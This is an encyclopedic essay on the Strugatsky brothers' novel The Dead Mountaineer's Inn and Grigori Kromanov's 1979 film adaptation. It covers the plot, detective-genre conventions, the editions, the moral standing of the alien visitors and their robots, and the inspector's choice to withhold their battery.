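# Dead Mountaineer's Hotel: the Strugatskys' novel, Kromanov's film and the question of what the inspector owed his suspects

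## The novel: a murder mystery that turns into science fiction

*The Dead Mountaineer's Inn* is a 1970 novel by the Russian science fiction writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. For most of its length it reads as a detective story. An avalanche cuts off a mountain hotel, a guest lies dead behind a locked door, and a police inspector on holiday there questions everyone else. Near the end he learns that four of the people at the hotel are two aliens and their two robots, and that they need his help to escape. He refuses, others overrule him, and the four die anyway. The Russian title, *Otel' "U pogibshego al'pinista"*, is also translated as *Dead Mountaineer's Hotel*, the usual name for Grigori Kromanov's 1979 film adaptation.

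Arkady (1925–1991) had trained as an interpreter of Japanese and English. Boris (1933–2012) worked as an astronomer and computer mathematician at the Pulkovo observatory until the mid-1960s. They wrote their major books together. Husmann (2004), in *The question of genre in the novels and novellas*, a Durham University thesis, prints a letter in which Boris explains that one brother sat at the typewriter with the other beside him, and that they polished each sentence until they typed it or threw it out. Their early books describe a happy socialist future. By the late 1960s they were writing darker books, which the authorities liked less, but the brothers remained popular with readers. In a 1967 poll, according to The Paris Review's *(Give Me That) Old-Time Socialist Utopia* (2015), four of the Soviet Union's top ten works of science fiction were theirs.

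### The story

Peter Glebsky, the narrator, is a police inspector who has two weeks' leave and badly wants to spend it alone. He investigates embezzlement, forgery and fraudulent papers rather than murder, and when the hotel's owner, Alek Snevar, asks about his speciality, he calls it boring. The exchange is in the opening chapter, which Flavorwire published in English in *Preview a Sci-Fi Murder Mystery from Russia’s Answer to Phillip K. Dick*. Snevar builds wind turbines and talks a great deal about a climber who fell to his death from the cliff opposite six years earlier. He keeps the climber's room as a museum, and the dead man's pipe is lit when he opens the room for Glebsky.

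More pranks follow. Somebody has carried a guest's shoes into the museum, wet footprints run along the corridor, and the maid, Kaisa, answers calls from empty rooms. At one point the guests queue for a shower where someone is singing, although everyone in the hotel seems to be in the queue.

The guests are odd. Du Barnstoker is a famous stage magician travelling with Brun, his late brother's child, whose sex Glebsky cannot work out. Simone is a physicist who plays billiards and climbs the hotel walls. Mr Moses is rich and rude and always carries a mug, and Mrs Moses is very beautiful. Olaf Andvarafors and Hinkus arrive later. Olaf is a Scandinavian so large that Glebsky thinks of him as a Viking, and Hinkus claims to be a youth counsellor on sick leave.

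Then Moses reports the theft of his gold watch, and Glebsky finds an anonymous note in his room warning him that Hinkus is a dangerous gangster. He searches Hinkus's room, finds the watch and a lady's pistol, and decides that somebody is framing him. That night an avalanche closes the only pass. A one-armed stranger, half dead from the snow, bursts in, asks for Olaf and faints. Glebsky expects to find Hinkus on the roof, but finds only a snowman in Hinkus's clothes.

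Glebsky and Snevar go to fetch Olaf, but his door is locked from the inside. Glebsky forces it and sees Olaf lying on his stomach with his head turned right round, so that his face points at the ceiling. One hand reaches towards a suitcase with an unfamiliar device in it. The window is open, but there are no footprints on the sill or in the snow nearby.

Glebsky now learns odd facts faster than he can make sense of them. Hinkus turns up bound under a table and will not name his attacker. Simone, in a panic, swears that he has just seen Mrs Moses dead, but when they go to look, she is reading a book. Snevar remembers noticing a mannequin of her in the couple's rooms. Lel, the hotel's St Bernard, finds a gun loaded with silver bullets in the snow and brings it in. The stranger wakes, gives his name as Luarvik L. Luarvik, and demands the suitcase. He insists that nobody murdered Olaf and that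 the device, which is dangerous, killed him. He tries to bribe Glebsky to let him take it away.

Glebsky makes more progress by bluffing than he has by detecting. He tells Hinkus that he already knows everything and needs only a confession, and Hinkus believes him. Hinkus belongs to a gang whose leader, the Champion, has sent him to track down a runaway known as Beelzebub, a sorcerer accompanied by an inhumanly strong woman. The Champion had used the pair in robberies. According to gang lore, Beelzebub would lose his powers if he killed, so Hinkus cannot make sense of Olaf's death. He first thought Du Barnstoker was the sorcerer, but has since decided it is Moses. He also expects the Champion to seize an aircraft, fly over the blocked pass and kill everyone at the hotel.

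Glebsky concludes that the Moseses are bandits and considers the case closed. But Simone, who has been making his own enquiries, says that Moses and Luarvik are aliens and that Mrs Moses and Olaf are their robots. Moses fell in with the gangsters soon after landing, believed them when they said they were fighting for a good cause, and fled once he understood what they were. An accident has since cut off the robots' power, and they have to recharge from portable accumulators. Olaf's was the device in the suitcase, and he did not reach it in time. Mrs Moses reached hers, which is why Simone saw her dead and then alive.

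Glebsky refuses to give up the suitcase, and after a quarrel Snevar and Simone hold him down and take it. They revive Olaf, and the aliens and robots set off on skis for their ship. The Champion's helicopter overtakes them in the valley and guns down all four. In an epilogue set more than twenty years later, Glebsky is retired and his conscience still troubles him.

### The rules of the game

Crime writers between the wars liked to treat the detective story as a contest between author and reader, fair if the reader gets every clue the detective gets and could, in principle, name the culprit first. Ronald Knox, an English priest who also wrote detective stories, drew up ten commandments for the contest in 1929. Scott Adlerberg, on the crime-fiction site Criminal Element, measures the Strugatskys against the best known of them: "All supernatural or preternatural agencies are ruled out as a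 matter of course."

That rule is practical, because a detective works by eliminating possibilities from a finite list. If a ghost might have come through the wall, a locked door clears nobody. Another of Knox's commandments limits technology for the same reason, forbidding undiscovered poisons and any appliance that needs a long scientific explanation at the end.

For a long time the brothers play fair with the reader and follow the conventions of detective fiction. They cut off the scene of the crime, as Agatha Christie did in *The Mousetrap*, and lock the room from the inside, a device as old as Poe. They introduce every suspect before the body is found, though Luarvik arrives only just before. By Husmann's count this takes 60 of the 162 pages, apparently to convince readers that they are reading a detective story. The brothers even give the ghost's pranks human culprits, as Knox would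 have wished, with Du Barnstoker confessing to many and Simone to some others. Because Glebsky narrates, the reader sees what he sees, including several clues to what the suspects are.

It is debatable whether the aliens break Knox's ban on the supernatural. Simone thinks they don't. In the Russian text he assures Glebsky that his solution contains no ghouls or mysticism, only pure science fiction. The accumulator breaks the rules more clearly, because it is exactly the sort of appliance that Knox wanted to keep out. But Knox never thought to forbid the brothers' biggest liberty, which is that there turns out to be no murder. Olaf has run out of power, and the locked door seemed puzzling only because everyone assumed that a killer must have gone through it.

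Ezra Glinter, writing in The Paris Review, thinks that neither the detective nor the reader could deduce the twist. Husmann is less sure. The guests chat about flying saucers over dinner on the first evening, which might have alerted a reader who knew the Strugatskys. Some versions also open with a mock newspaper item about little yellow-green men, with three legs and eight eyes each, who have landed near a place called Mur. Husmann thinks this epigraph gives away the twist; Boris replied that it was only a joke about the manners of the official Soviet press. A reader might well guess at aliens from hints like these, but Glinter seems right that they are not enough to deduce a robot with a flat battery.

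All this has some bearing on how harshly to judge Glebsky. *The Edge of the Imaginable*, a review in Electric Literature, asks what happens to a detective story when no solution is too implausible. In Glebsky's case, his method stops working and he has no way of telling. Snevar tells him, roughly, that he is looking for alibis, clues and motives in a case where those words may have lost their meaning. Husmann calls him stubborn and narrow-minded, and by the end he is. But readers who laugh at him for not believing in aliens have probably made the same mistake, since they too have spent well over a hundred pages looking for a murderer.

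### What the brothers were trying to do

Boris told Husmann in a letter of June 1998 that the brothers' own title for the book was *The Murder Case*, with a subtitle that the English edition renders as *One More Last Rite for the Detective Genre*. They were fond of detective fiction. Arkady read English well and knew Rex Stout, Erle Stanley Gardner, Dashiell Hammett and John le Carré, who were unfamiliar to the Russian public because the state had all but banished the genre in the 1930s. Adlerberg suggests that the brothers were also weary after years of struggle with the authorities, and wanted to write a light commercial mystery that would be fun to work on and give the censors nothing to worry about.

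Accounts differ on whether the Strugatskys planned to turn their mystery into a story about aliens. Glinter, drawing on Boris's 1999 memoir, *Comments on the Way Left Behind*, calls the change practically involuntary. But Boris also writes in the memoir that the brothers had long considered an ordinary commercial mystery, then decided to experiment by switching abruptly to a completely different story at the point where readers expect a clever solution. The novel's subtitle fits Boris's account of a plan better.

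Boris thought the book was solid and readable, but that its experiment, the switch from murder mystery to science fiction, had failed. One difficulty is that the new story was meant to replace the usual explanation, yet Simone still has to account to the inspector for the body, the suitcase, the one-armed man and the wife who seemed dead and then alive, much as Poirot would. In the first chapter Snevar tells Glebsky that the unknown goes flat and gray as soon as it becomes known, and this is true of the aliens too.

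Boris Dralyuk, in an essay that Glinter quotes, reads the collapse of the detective plot as a comment on the Soviet system, which also should have worked in theory but was messier in reality. The idea is attractive, but it depends on the mystery going unsolved. Simone's account answers every question Glebsky leaves open, so only Glebsky's way of looking for answers fails.

### Editors, editions and translations

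The magazine *Yunost* ("Youth") serialised the novel in three issues, from September to November 1970. (Husmann's bibliography mistakenly has it running into December.) The mystery did not get past the editors as easily as the brothers may have hoped. Boris wrote in the 1998 letter that officials at various publishing houses and magazines worked on the text for years, and that its lack of politics bothered them. They also disliked how much the characters drank. Several versions resulted, with neo-fascists in place of gangsters and coffee in place of grog. The neo-fascists date from the magazine serial. Much of the drinking was cut in 1983, when a children's edition had to fit an anti-alcohol campaign.

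A 1988 German translation shows how far the editors' political additions could go. In it the Champion is Kurt Schwabach, a former SS officer living in hiding. He has links to a group named the Blue Swastika, and he robs an archive of files on fugitive Nazis on the orders of a Senator Goldenwasser, in whom Husmann recognises the American conservative Barry Goldwater. Husmann found none of this in the Russian edition from the Moscow publisher Tekst, assumed that somebody had cut it to make the book less political, and wrote to Boris to ask. In fact, editors had added the politics, and Boris named the Tekst edition as the closest to what he and Arkady had originally written.

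The English publication history is shorter but muddled. WorldCat records that Melville House published Josh Billings's translation, *The Dead Mountaineer's Inn*, in 2015, with an introduction by the novelist Jeff VanderMeer. Penguin Random House's page for the book advertises it as the "first-ever English translation". Glinter, however, described the book as "reissued" in a "new translation", and Open Library lists a hardcover titled *Inspector Glebsky's Puzzle* from the New York firm Richardson, Steirman & Black, dated December 1988.

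That earlier book almost certainly never existed. The bibliographic site Author Wars lists *Inspector Glebsky's Puzzle* with an ISBN and a price of $16.95 but marks it as unpublished. Its entry traces the listings to an advance announcement and quotes the third edition of the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, which called the book "a ghost title" because the publisher had gone out of business. The announcement was plausible at the time, since Richardson and Steirman had published another Strugatsky novel, *The Time Wanderers*, in 1986. The encyclopedia's current entry, *Strugatski, Arkady and Boris*, gives Billings's translation as the only one in English, so the publisher's claim stands.

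## What the suspects are: two aliens and two robots

Two of the four suspects, Mr Moses and Luarvik, are living visitors from another world who have disguised themselves as people. The other two, Olaf and Mrs Moses, are robots that belong to them and are alien only in origin. Short accounts of the novel often describe all four as alien androids. SF in Translation's review, *The Dead Mountaineer’s Inn by Arkady & Boris Strugatsky*, gives the explanation as "alien-robots". A blog post of the same title by marco correctly says that some of the guests turn out to be robots, but not whose robots they are.

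The distinction between the aliens and the robots is easy to overlook because the four hide together and die together, but it affects almost every question about how Glebsky treats them. A person can owe a good deal to a stranded traveller and nothing to the traveller's luggage, and it is not obvious whether Olaf, one of the robots, is more like the traveller or the luggage.

### The visitors and their machines

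Moses is thickset and bad-tempered, and he drinks all day from a mug that, as Adlerberg notes on Criminal Element, always looks full. Glinter calls him an alcoholic in The Paris Review, and any hotel guest would assume the same, but he is really an observer for his own people. He also wrote the anonymous note that sent Glebsky after Hinkus. Luarvik is a kind of pilot who talks oddly, and the SF in Translation reviewer doubts that Luarvik is his real name. Husmann explains that it would be very dangerous for either of them to appear in his true form.

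The robots pass for human more easily than Luarvik does. Olaf is hearty as well as huge. Mrs Moses passes as a rich man's wife, and at dinner on the first evening, when the guests are comparing strange events, she says somebody has been staring in at her window. In the Champion's robberies she supplied the strength. Olaf's job is less clear. He arrives separately, as if unconnected to the Moseses, but he has an accumulator in his luggage, and Luarvik comes through an avalanche asking for him.

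The accumulators are rechargeable batteries that power the robots. Moses and Luarvik do not run on them, but they have little chance of getting away without working robots.

### What Glebsky had to go on

Glebsky is certain at a glance that Olaf is dead, which seems reasonable because Olaf's head is facing backwards. The ordinary explanation is that someone broke his neck. The killer would have had to be strong enough to overpower a giant and clever enough to get out through a locked door or cross fresh snow without leaving tracks. Simone's explanation is that Olaf is a robot that lost power and fell, and a robot's neck may turn further than a human's. A doctor could probably have decided between the two in a few minutes, because a dead man cools and stiffens and his blood settles, and only a very thorough disguise would imitate all that. But the hotel has no doctor, the pass is blocked,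 and Glebsky's own experience is with forged papers.

He has less excuse in the case of Mrs Moses. When Simone swears that somebody has killed her, Glebsky tells him coldly that he was disgustingly drunk. This is a good theory given how much the guests drink, and it becomes more plausible when Snevar remembers seeing a mannequin of her as the couple moved in, which a drunk man could have mistaken for a corpse. The other explanation is that the mannequin was Mrs Moses herself, a robot without power. Only the first explanation requires a dummy separate from Mrs Moses, so to test it Glebsky needed to search the couple's rooms for the dummy, or to see it and Mrs Moses at the same time.

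Snevar, who likes zombies, thinks she died and came back as one. Earlier, over port with Glebsky, he suggested that Brun was a zombie, "a sexless creature animated by magic". He was wrong about Brun and about the magic, but his idea of a body that moves only while something outside it supplies the force is closer to the truth than anything Glebsky comes up with. Simone later concedes that Snevar was right about Moses not being human.

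The ordinary explanation is strongest for Luarvik. A crook collecting a dead accomplice's loot would also try to buy the suitcase, and a foreigner who had nearly frozen to death might well talk strangely. Luarvik presumably hoped to get the device out of Glebsky's hands by blaming it for Olaf's death. The lie was a bad mistake because it gave the inspector a reason not to try the best test available, which was to connect the device to Olaf and see whether he got up.

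Even after Moses has told him the truth, Glebsky worries, in a passage that marco copies out, that he knows about the apparatus only from Moses. The story sounds true, but it could be "just a very consistent picture of something whose truth was completely different", and he wishes he had found the question that would have exposed it as false. The worry is fair, since witnesses can agree on a story beforehand, and Glebsky must have heard plenty of consistent false stories in his years on fraud. But he could have tried an experiment on Olaf instead of looking for a question to put to Moses. The risk was that, if Moses was lying, the experiment meant handing an unknown device to a gang.

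The last clue is Mrs Moses's strength, but the witness is Hinkus, a frightened gangster who believes in sorcerers. Glebsky can put the story down to gang legend, though he could have tested it by asking her to lift something heavy. One of Hinkus's remarks deserved more attention. Explaining why the avalanche might not hold Beelzebub, he says that the woman, "or whoever she is", could dig through any blockage in no time if her master just fitted her with buckets in place of hands, like an excavator. Hinkus thinks he is talking about magic, but his description suggests a machine.

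Each clue has a reasonable ordinary explanation, but Glebsky needs a different one every time (a very strong killer, a drunk, a dummy, a thief and a superstitious gangster), while Simone can explain them all in one way. Glebsky is right that this doesn't prove Simone's account. Olaf's revival comes close to proving it, since he gets up once Simone and Snevar have taken the accumulator to him. Adlerberg thinks that only indeterminacy triumphs at the end, and Glebsky never settles on one version of events. But it is hard to think of an ordinary explanation for how Olaf could leave on skis after somebody had broken his neck.

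### Moral standing and legal personhood

Even if Olaf is a machine, that does not settle how people ought to treat him. A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that people can wrong the being itself. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, while someone who slashes a painting may wrong its owner but not the painting. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being this standing. Many say it is the capacity to feel, which means things can go well or badly from the being's own point of view. Others say it is the ability to reason, or to make plans and care how they turn out.

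Legal personhood and moral standing can each exist without the other. A legal person is anything that a legal system recognises as a holder of rights and duties, and lawmakers can grant that status to whatever they find it useful to recognise. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, though nobody thinks it suffers when it loses. In slave-owning societies, the law treated people who plainly had moral standing as property.

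The Strugatskys' comic example is Lel, the St Bernard. Snevar introduces him as sapient and says he understands three European languages. Over port, Snevar and Glebsky agree that Lel can think and that no scientific dolt will ever accept it. A dog doesn't need to be that clever to have moral standing, and being clever doesn't give Lel the legal right to sue.

Moses and Luarvik are in a similar position. Moses reasons, deceives, regrets his time with the gang and is ready to give up his life for Luarvik's, so he has moral standing on any of the usual views. His legal position is much worse, because no country has legislated for visitors from other planets. It therefore hardly matters whether the hotel is in Norway or Sweden, as Husmann guesses from the names and the currency (Denmark has no slopes steep enough). A generous court might still treat Moses as a person, but it would have more trouble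 with Olaf. If it accepted that Moses could own property, it would probably regard Olaf as his.

### Was there a victim?

Penguin Random House advertises a victim who "may not even be human". Husmann goes further and thinks Simone's explanation means there was no murder, and so no case, because Olaf "is not even a living being".

The conclusion is right, but it does not depend on what Olaf is. If he had been a man with a weak heart who collapsed while reaching for his pills, there would still have been no murder, because nobody did anything to him. And if death has to be permanent, Olaf did not die on the floor of his room, even if he is the sort of thing that can die. In the same sense, a patient whose heart stops on the operating table and starts again has not died.

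It is harder to say whether there was a victim. Something that can start up again as good as new may still be wronged while it is off. A patient under a general anaesthetic is also out of action and will come round if other people do their jobs, but one can still wrong that patient by stealing from them or locking up a drug needed to wake them. If Olaf has moral standing, Glebsky wrongs him in a similar way for as long as he keeps the accumulator as evidence. Otherwise, he wrongs only the aliens, who need their robot back.

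The example of the anaesthetic shows that a pause does not take away moral standing, but not that Olaf had any to begin with. To know that, we would have to know whether anything mattered to him while he was running, and the reader has as much trouble judging this as Glebsky had interpreting the clues. Olaf collapsed with a hand stretched towards the suitcase, which looks like a wish to go on existing, but a robot lawnmower also heads for its charger when its battery is low. Mrs Moses was reading a book when Simone and Glebsky came in. She may have been enjoying it, or she may just have needed something to do in front of visitors to pass for a lady of leisure. Both robots have to seem human, so we would expect them to behave like humans whether or not they feel anything.

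The question becomes more pressing in the valley, where Olaf stops for a second time and nobody restarts him. Husmann writes that "they all die in a hail of bullets", and also calls the Moseses victims in the same sentence that says Olaf is not a living being. Mrs Moses is no more alive than he is, though Husmann may only be using the couple's name as shorthand for the husband. Anyone who takes the distinction between living beings and machines seriously has to say that the Champion killed two people in the valley and wrecked two machines. A strict lawyer could add that murder is ordinarily the killing of a human being, so the Champion might have murdered nobody, not even Moses or Luarvik. But shooting Moses was plainly a terrible wrong, whether or not it was murder in law, so the legal definition doesn't settle whether Olaf was wronged either.

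### Who only appears to be human

Husmann compares the novel with the work of Philip K. Dick, who described his "grand theme" as "who is human and who only appears (masquerades) as human?" In Dick's story *Second Variety*, soldiers in a future war face killing machines that look exactly like people, and must keep working out which is which. Husmann finds a similar subject in the Strugatskys but thinks they are more interested in who behaves humanely, which has little to do with biology. Moses, who would die for Luarvik, does better by this measure than the inspector.

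The comparison works well for Moses. It also shows a difference in who is in danger. Dick's soldiers die if they take a machine for a man, whereas at the hotel the guests in disguise are at risk and need somebody to believe them. But Olaf and Mrs Moses, the guests who most resemble Dick's machines, get little attention. Husmann credits the aliens with humanity and does not ask whether the robots have any.

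The robots have no real advocate in the story either, judging by Husmann's account of the last quarrel. Moses is willing to sacrifice himself for Luarvik. Snevar appeals to reason and human conscience on behalf of the visitors, and Simone wants them to escape. Nobody argues that Olaf should have the accumulator because he needs it. Simone and Snevar do revive him, which is more than Glebsky was prepared to do, but they may have done it to help the aliens, since Moses had asked for the device so that he and Luarvik could get away.

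The epilogue comes closest to recognition, but it is vague. By Glebsky's account, his wife talks about the trouble he made for "Moses and the rest of them". He says that on his worst days he would like to find one of them and ask to be forgiven, but he does not say whether it would have to be one of the living aliens rather than a robot.

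## Hold them or let them go: the inspector's argument and the replies

By the last chapter Glebsky has the suitcase and a Luger, and Simone, Snevar and Moses all want him to hand over the accumulator. He has reasons for refusing, some of them good, but they are easy to forget because the story ends so badly.

Glebsky argues that one law covers everyone, that Moses took part in robberies, that nobody has proved Moses is an alien, and that a policeman acting alone has no authority to free suspects. In the English translation, he accuses Simone of knowing nothing about the law and of imagining that people have one law and "ghouls" have another. Then he waves the Luger and offers to forget the law for a moment and suppose that the four are aliens and victims of blackmail. He asks what Moses, who has admitted to being an observer, is observing. As far as he remembers, aliens on Earth in science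 fiction novels are usually spying ahead of an invasion, and he asks Simone what an earthling's duty would be in that case.

This argument is cleverer than it sounds, because Glebsky would have to hold the four whether or not Simone was right about them, either to bring criminals to court or to protect the planet from aliens. But his only evidence of an invasion is that novelists like to write about them. What he knows of Moses is evidence against one, because a competent spy would not have believed the first gangsters he met when they said they were fighting for a good cause. Confiscating a battery would also probably do little against an invasion fleet.

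### Deceived, blackmailed or both?

Simone answers the charge of robbery by saying that Moses knew nothing about life on Earth, so the gang could easily lie to him about its cause and then, in Husmann's retelling, exploit him. Glebsky mentions blackmail in his own speech, granting it for the sake of argument, so presumably somebody had pleaded it. The gang most likely did both, deceiving Moses to recruit him and threatening him to keep him. A threat to expose him would have been enough, since appearing in his true form was dangerous.

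The two excuses work differently in law because deceit affects what Moses meant to do. A man who carries off a safe because his friends have told him it is theirs is not a thief, but a man who knows he is robbing a bank is, even if he believes the money will go to the poor. Moses could resemble either man, depending on how much he understood about banks.

Duress is the defence that a person broke the law because of a serious threat. Courts that allow it generally require a threat of death or serious injury and no safe way out. An ordinary blackmailer's threat to reveal a secret does not meet that standard, but Moses's secret could get him killed. English courts also refuse the defence to someone who joined a criminal gang and should have foreseen that its members might threaten him. The deceit helps Moses here too, because he thought he was joining something else. Mrs Moses, who supplied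 the strength, either has the same defence or, if she is only a machine, was a tool and needs no defence.

So a court might well acquit Moses on grounds of duress. But that decision isn't Glebsky's to make, and the robberies still give him a reason to arrest Moses and his wife. They give him much less reason to hold Luarvik, whose only known offence is trying to bribe a policeman, and none to hold Olaf, who on Glebsky's own theory is the murder victim.

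### The Champion's approach

Even someone who accepts that Glebsky could arrest Moses might think there was no time for it. This is an argument from necessity, the defence that breaking a rule was the only way to prevent a greater harm. The avalanche has blocked the pass, no police can get through, and Glebsky would be defending the hotel with a pistol against a gang in an aircraft.

Even if Moses is an ordinary crook and not an alien, a gang is coming to kill him. Glebsky learned this from Hinkus, a gangster with no reason to do Moses a favour. A policeman who takes someone prisoner is responsible for keeping that person alive. The law Glebsky keeps citing includes that duty, and he had no good way to carry it out.

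The defence works only if Glebsky had no way to save the four except by letting them go. His one other option was to return the accumulator and keep everyone in the hotel under arrest, where Olaf and Mrs Moses would have been formidable guards. But once Olaf was on his feet, Glebsky could hardly have stopped the four from leaving, so in practice returning the accumulator meant letting them go.

### Whose law?

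Glebsky says he has no authority to negotiate with vampires and aliens. Husmann objects that Glebsky is still quite ready to apply "his" law to them. Strictly speaking, the two positions are consistent, since a constable can arrest a foreign tourist without having the power to sign a treaty with the tourist's government. But if lawmakers never thought about aliens, Glebsky's right to hold them is as doubtful as his right to release them, and he worries only about releasing them. He is keeping something the visitors need, and he decides to go on keeping it every time somebody asks for it back, yet he treats detention as what happens if he makes no decision.

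According to Husmann, Snevar equates being rational with doing what human conscience requires. Husmann draws the moral that no law can provide for every event, so civilised people must sometimes discard the rules and take responsibility themselves. In the Russian text, Glebsky calls his critics windbags and says that Snevar is looking after his business and that Simone is just an intellectual on holiday. This is rude, but neither of them will have to explain the decision to a superior.

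Glebsky also has a reason to distrust his own conscience, because Luarvik has offered him money for the suitcase. A fraud inspector like Glebsky would find it hard to believe an officer who gave a briber what he wanted and claimed to have acted on conscience.

### What Glebsky could have known

Glebsky's best defense is that he had good reason to doubt what he heard. The hotel was full of hoaxes. Du Barnstoker and Simone had been playing ghost, somebody had apparently planted a stolen watch on Hinkus, and anonymous notes kept turning up. Luarvik had lied to him about the device. Then Simone, one of the hoaxers, told him the strangest story yet, and Moses, a chief suspect, confirmed it.

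Erickson (2026), reviewing the film in *Dead Mountaineer's Hotel*, had much the same trouble. The review asks how Glebsky can take Moses at his word, and who would believe Glebsky if he reported the alien story. Erickson waited for the film to confirm that story, but it never did. The essays in the film's disc release treat Glebsky as a bureaucrat who betrays stranded aliens. Erickson got perhaps half of that impression from the film, and thinks Glebsky shows extraordinary patience and tries first to understand.

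Husmann is harsher, and thinks that once Moses has explained himself, Glebsky knows the story is true and cannot admit it to anyone else. That probably goes too far, since in the passage marco copies out, Glebsky still wonders whether he has missed the question that would expose the story as false. But he is not sure it is false either. After Simone and Snevar have overpowered him, he notices, deep down, a faint relief that the situation no longer depends on him and that others have taken the responsibility. He would not feel relieved if he were certain that robbers were getting away.

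Someone that unsure ought to compare the possible mistakes. If Glebsky let four crooks go, the police could look for them again once the pass was open. If he held four innocent travellers until the Champion arrived, nobody could undo the mistake. So he only needed to think that Simone might be right, and he seems to have thought so. The comparison would change if the device were a weapon, and Glebsky could not rule that out, since Luarvik had called it dangerous.

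### The film's closing speech

At the end of Kromanov's film, Glebsky argues his case once more. In *Stop This Goddamn Hypnosis!*, Page (2024) describes him sitting behind a desk in full police uniform and speaking straight to the camera, like a man on trial. Glebsky says he is a lawman, not a scientist. He argues that if the suspects are not human, we should not care what happens to them, and if they are human, they are criminals and must face justice. He starts out composed but panics as he talks, and Page thinks he is trying to convince himself.

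Glebsky's argument is a dilemma, and it fails on either account of what the suspects were. It is attractive because he seems blameless without having to find out which account is true.

Even if the visitors were not human, people could still wrong them. Glebsky would presumably agree that shooting the St Bernard would wrong the dog. And even if nobody had to care about the visitors, that would be no reason to hold them, since a man who did not care what happened to them could just as well have given them their battery. The invasion theory in the novel is far-fetched, but it would at least be a reason to hold them.

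If they were instead human, Glebsky could arrest the ones he suspected of robbery, but he owed them a trial. They died on a mountainside under fire from a helicopter without getting one. If he really believes they were human criminals, he should regard their deaths as a crime against his own prisoners, not as justice.

### Changing the facts

Some of Glebsky's claims depend on details of the case that could easily have been different. If Moses had never robbed anyone, Glebsky would be holding the four over a bribe and Olaf's murder, and Simone could clear up the murder by connecting the accumulator. The same law would still apply to everyone, but most of the four would soon be free to go under it.

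Glebsky's case is strongest if nobody is hunting Moses. He could then wait for the pass to open, have experts examine the suitcase and let a court hear Moses's story. His lack of authority would be a good reason to wait, because he could soon ask somebody who had it. Waiting would still do some harm, since the visitors would have to fear exposure. But avoiding a delay is a much weaker reason to knock down a policeman than preventing a massacre.

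If Moses and Luarvik had died in the avalanche, only the robots would be left. If the robots were mere equipment, Glebsky could not arrest them. He could only put them in storage, and there would be nobody to claim them. But if he insisted on arresting one of them, Mrs Moses, for the robberies, he would be treating her as someone who can be guilty, and it would be odd to then deny that anyone could wrong her. If the same law covers everyone and she counts as a person, she also has a prisoner's rights.

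Thieves might also have made the whole story up. Another LibraryThing reviewer expected this twist, with Glebsky believing the science fiction explanation and letting the criminals escape with the device. If the story had been false, he would have been right to keep the suitcase, and Simone and Snevar would have been fooled. But the Champion would still be coming, and Glebsky would still owe his prisoners protection.

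The claim that one law covers everyone therefore holds in every version, but it settles very little, because the law that lets Glebsky arrest suspects also obliges him to keep them safe. His doubts about the aliens matter less than he thinks, since Moses is in danger wherever he comes from. His lack of authority matters a lot only when there is time to consult someone.

### Who caused the deaths

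In the novel the Champion's gang does the killing and bears most of the blame. Husmann nevertheless sees the ending as a consequence of Glebsky's incompetence, and the order of events partly supports this. Simone and Snevar get the suitcase only after a quarrel and a struggle, Olaf has to recharge, and the helicopter catches the four while they are still skiing towards their ship. They might have reached it if they had left earlier, though nobody can say how much earlier.

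Glebsky did not cause all the delay. Luarvik wasted time on a lie and a bribe, and Moses explained himself to Glebsky only after Simone had worked out what Moses was. One could also blame Simone and Snevar, since the four visitors could not have set out without the accumulator and were easy targets in the open valley. But staying at the hotel would probably have been no safer, because Hinkus expected the Champion to kill everyone there. Simone and Snevar gave the visitors a chance, though a worse one than they would have had a few hours earlier.

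Glebsky may be much more to blame in the film, depending on who sent the helicopter. Page writes that he calls in the military, whose missiles kill the aliens and set off an avalanche that kills the people left at the hotel. Glebsky must survive, since he makes the speech. Erickson describes a helicopter firing rockets at the fleeing guests, but cannot tell whether this is a military action or criminals covering their tracks. In Gallerix's *"The Murder Case" (Hotel "At the Dead Climber’s")*, Hinkus summons the gang's helicopter while Glebsky waits for a police one that he could not have called, because the radio was down. That summary is unreliable and seems to mix the novel with the film.

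Only Page says that Glebsky called for the attackers. Erickson looked for an explanation of the helicopter and did not find one, which would be strange if the film plainly showed the inspector sending for it. It is safer to treat the call as Page's interpretation. If Page is right, the film's Glebsky not only lost time but also brought in the killers, even if he only wanted them to make arrests.

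### The epilogue

More than twenty years after the events of the novel, Glebsky has retired on a good pension. He sometimes tells his youngest granddaughter the story with a different ending, in which the aliens fly safely home in a gleaming rocket and the police arrive in time to catch the Champion's gang.

The inspector's superiors always backed him, and he notes that formally it all turned out well. But on dull shifts, lonely walks and sleepless nights he has asked himself whether he was right, and when he has a fever he sees the wild, inhuman scene again.

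Glebsky's wife tells him that the gangsters would have come to the hotel in any case and most likely killed everyone still there. He thinks this is undoubtedly true, but in another passage that marco quotes he admits, "I myself have taught her to say these things", and adds that she now takes them for her own ideas. Her agreement is therefore weak support, as a fraud inspector ought to know. The argument still has some merit, because the Champion might have taken revenge on the guests if the visitors had got away sooner. But Glebsky did not give this reason at the time.

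According to Husmann, Simone met the inspector several times afterwards but never spoke to him. Simone later died in the mountains on an expedition to find proof of the aliens' visit.

Glebsky could have a bad conscience without having done wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel differently from any bystander, and that we would think it strange if he didn't. But Glebsky wants the visitors to forgive him, and people usually ask for forgiveness when they think they have done wrong. In the Russian text he insists that he did everything correctly and is clean before God, the law and other people, but says his conscience still hurts.

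## The 1979 film and its cult status

Grigori Kromanov's film begins with words from the novel's epilogue. As Glebsky drives up through the snow, his older self says in voice-over that on dull shifts or sleepless nights he often recalls what happened. Pinkerton quotes the line in *Futures and Pasts*, a column for the New York cinema Metrograph. The film's audience therefore knows before Glebsky reaches the hotel that the case still troubles him, which readers of the novel learn only in the last pages.

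### Building a hotel in the West

Kromanov (1926–1984) came from the Russian community of pre-war Estonia and worked for Tallinnfilm, the republic's state studio. His swashbuckler *The Last Relic* sold 772,000 tickets in Estonia, enough for half the population, and more than 40 million people saw the Russian version across the Soviet Union. This success left him with less freedom. The Estonian Film Institute's *Estonian Film Classics* explains that the studio had to fulfil central plans, and that several stories Kromanov had developed himself were slowed or stopped while he directed what the plans required. *Dead Mountaineer's Hotel* was his last film.

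The brothers developed the script with Kromanov, whose wife, Irena Veisaitė, was assistant director. The crew built a three-storey set for the interiors in a Tallinn tennis hall. For the exteriors, the production designer, Tõnu Virve, built a full-size hotel from Estonian timber in the mountains near Almaty, Kazakhstan, 2,300 metres above sea level, where it still stands.

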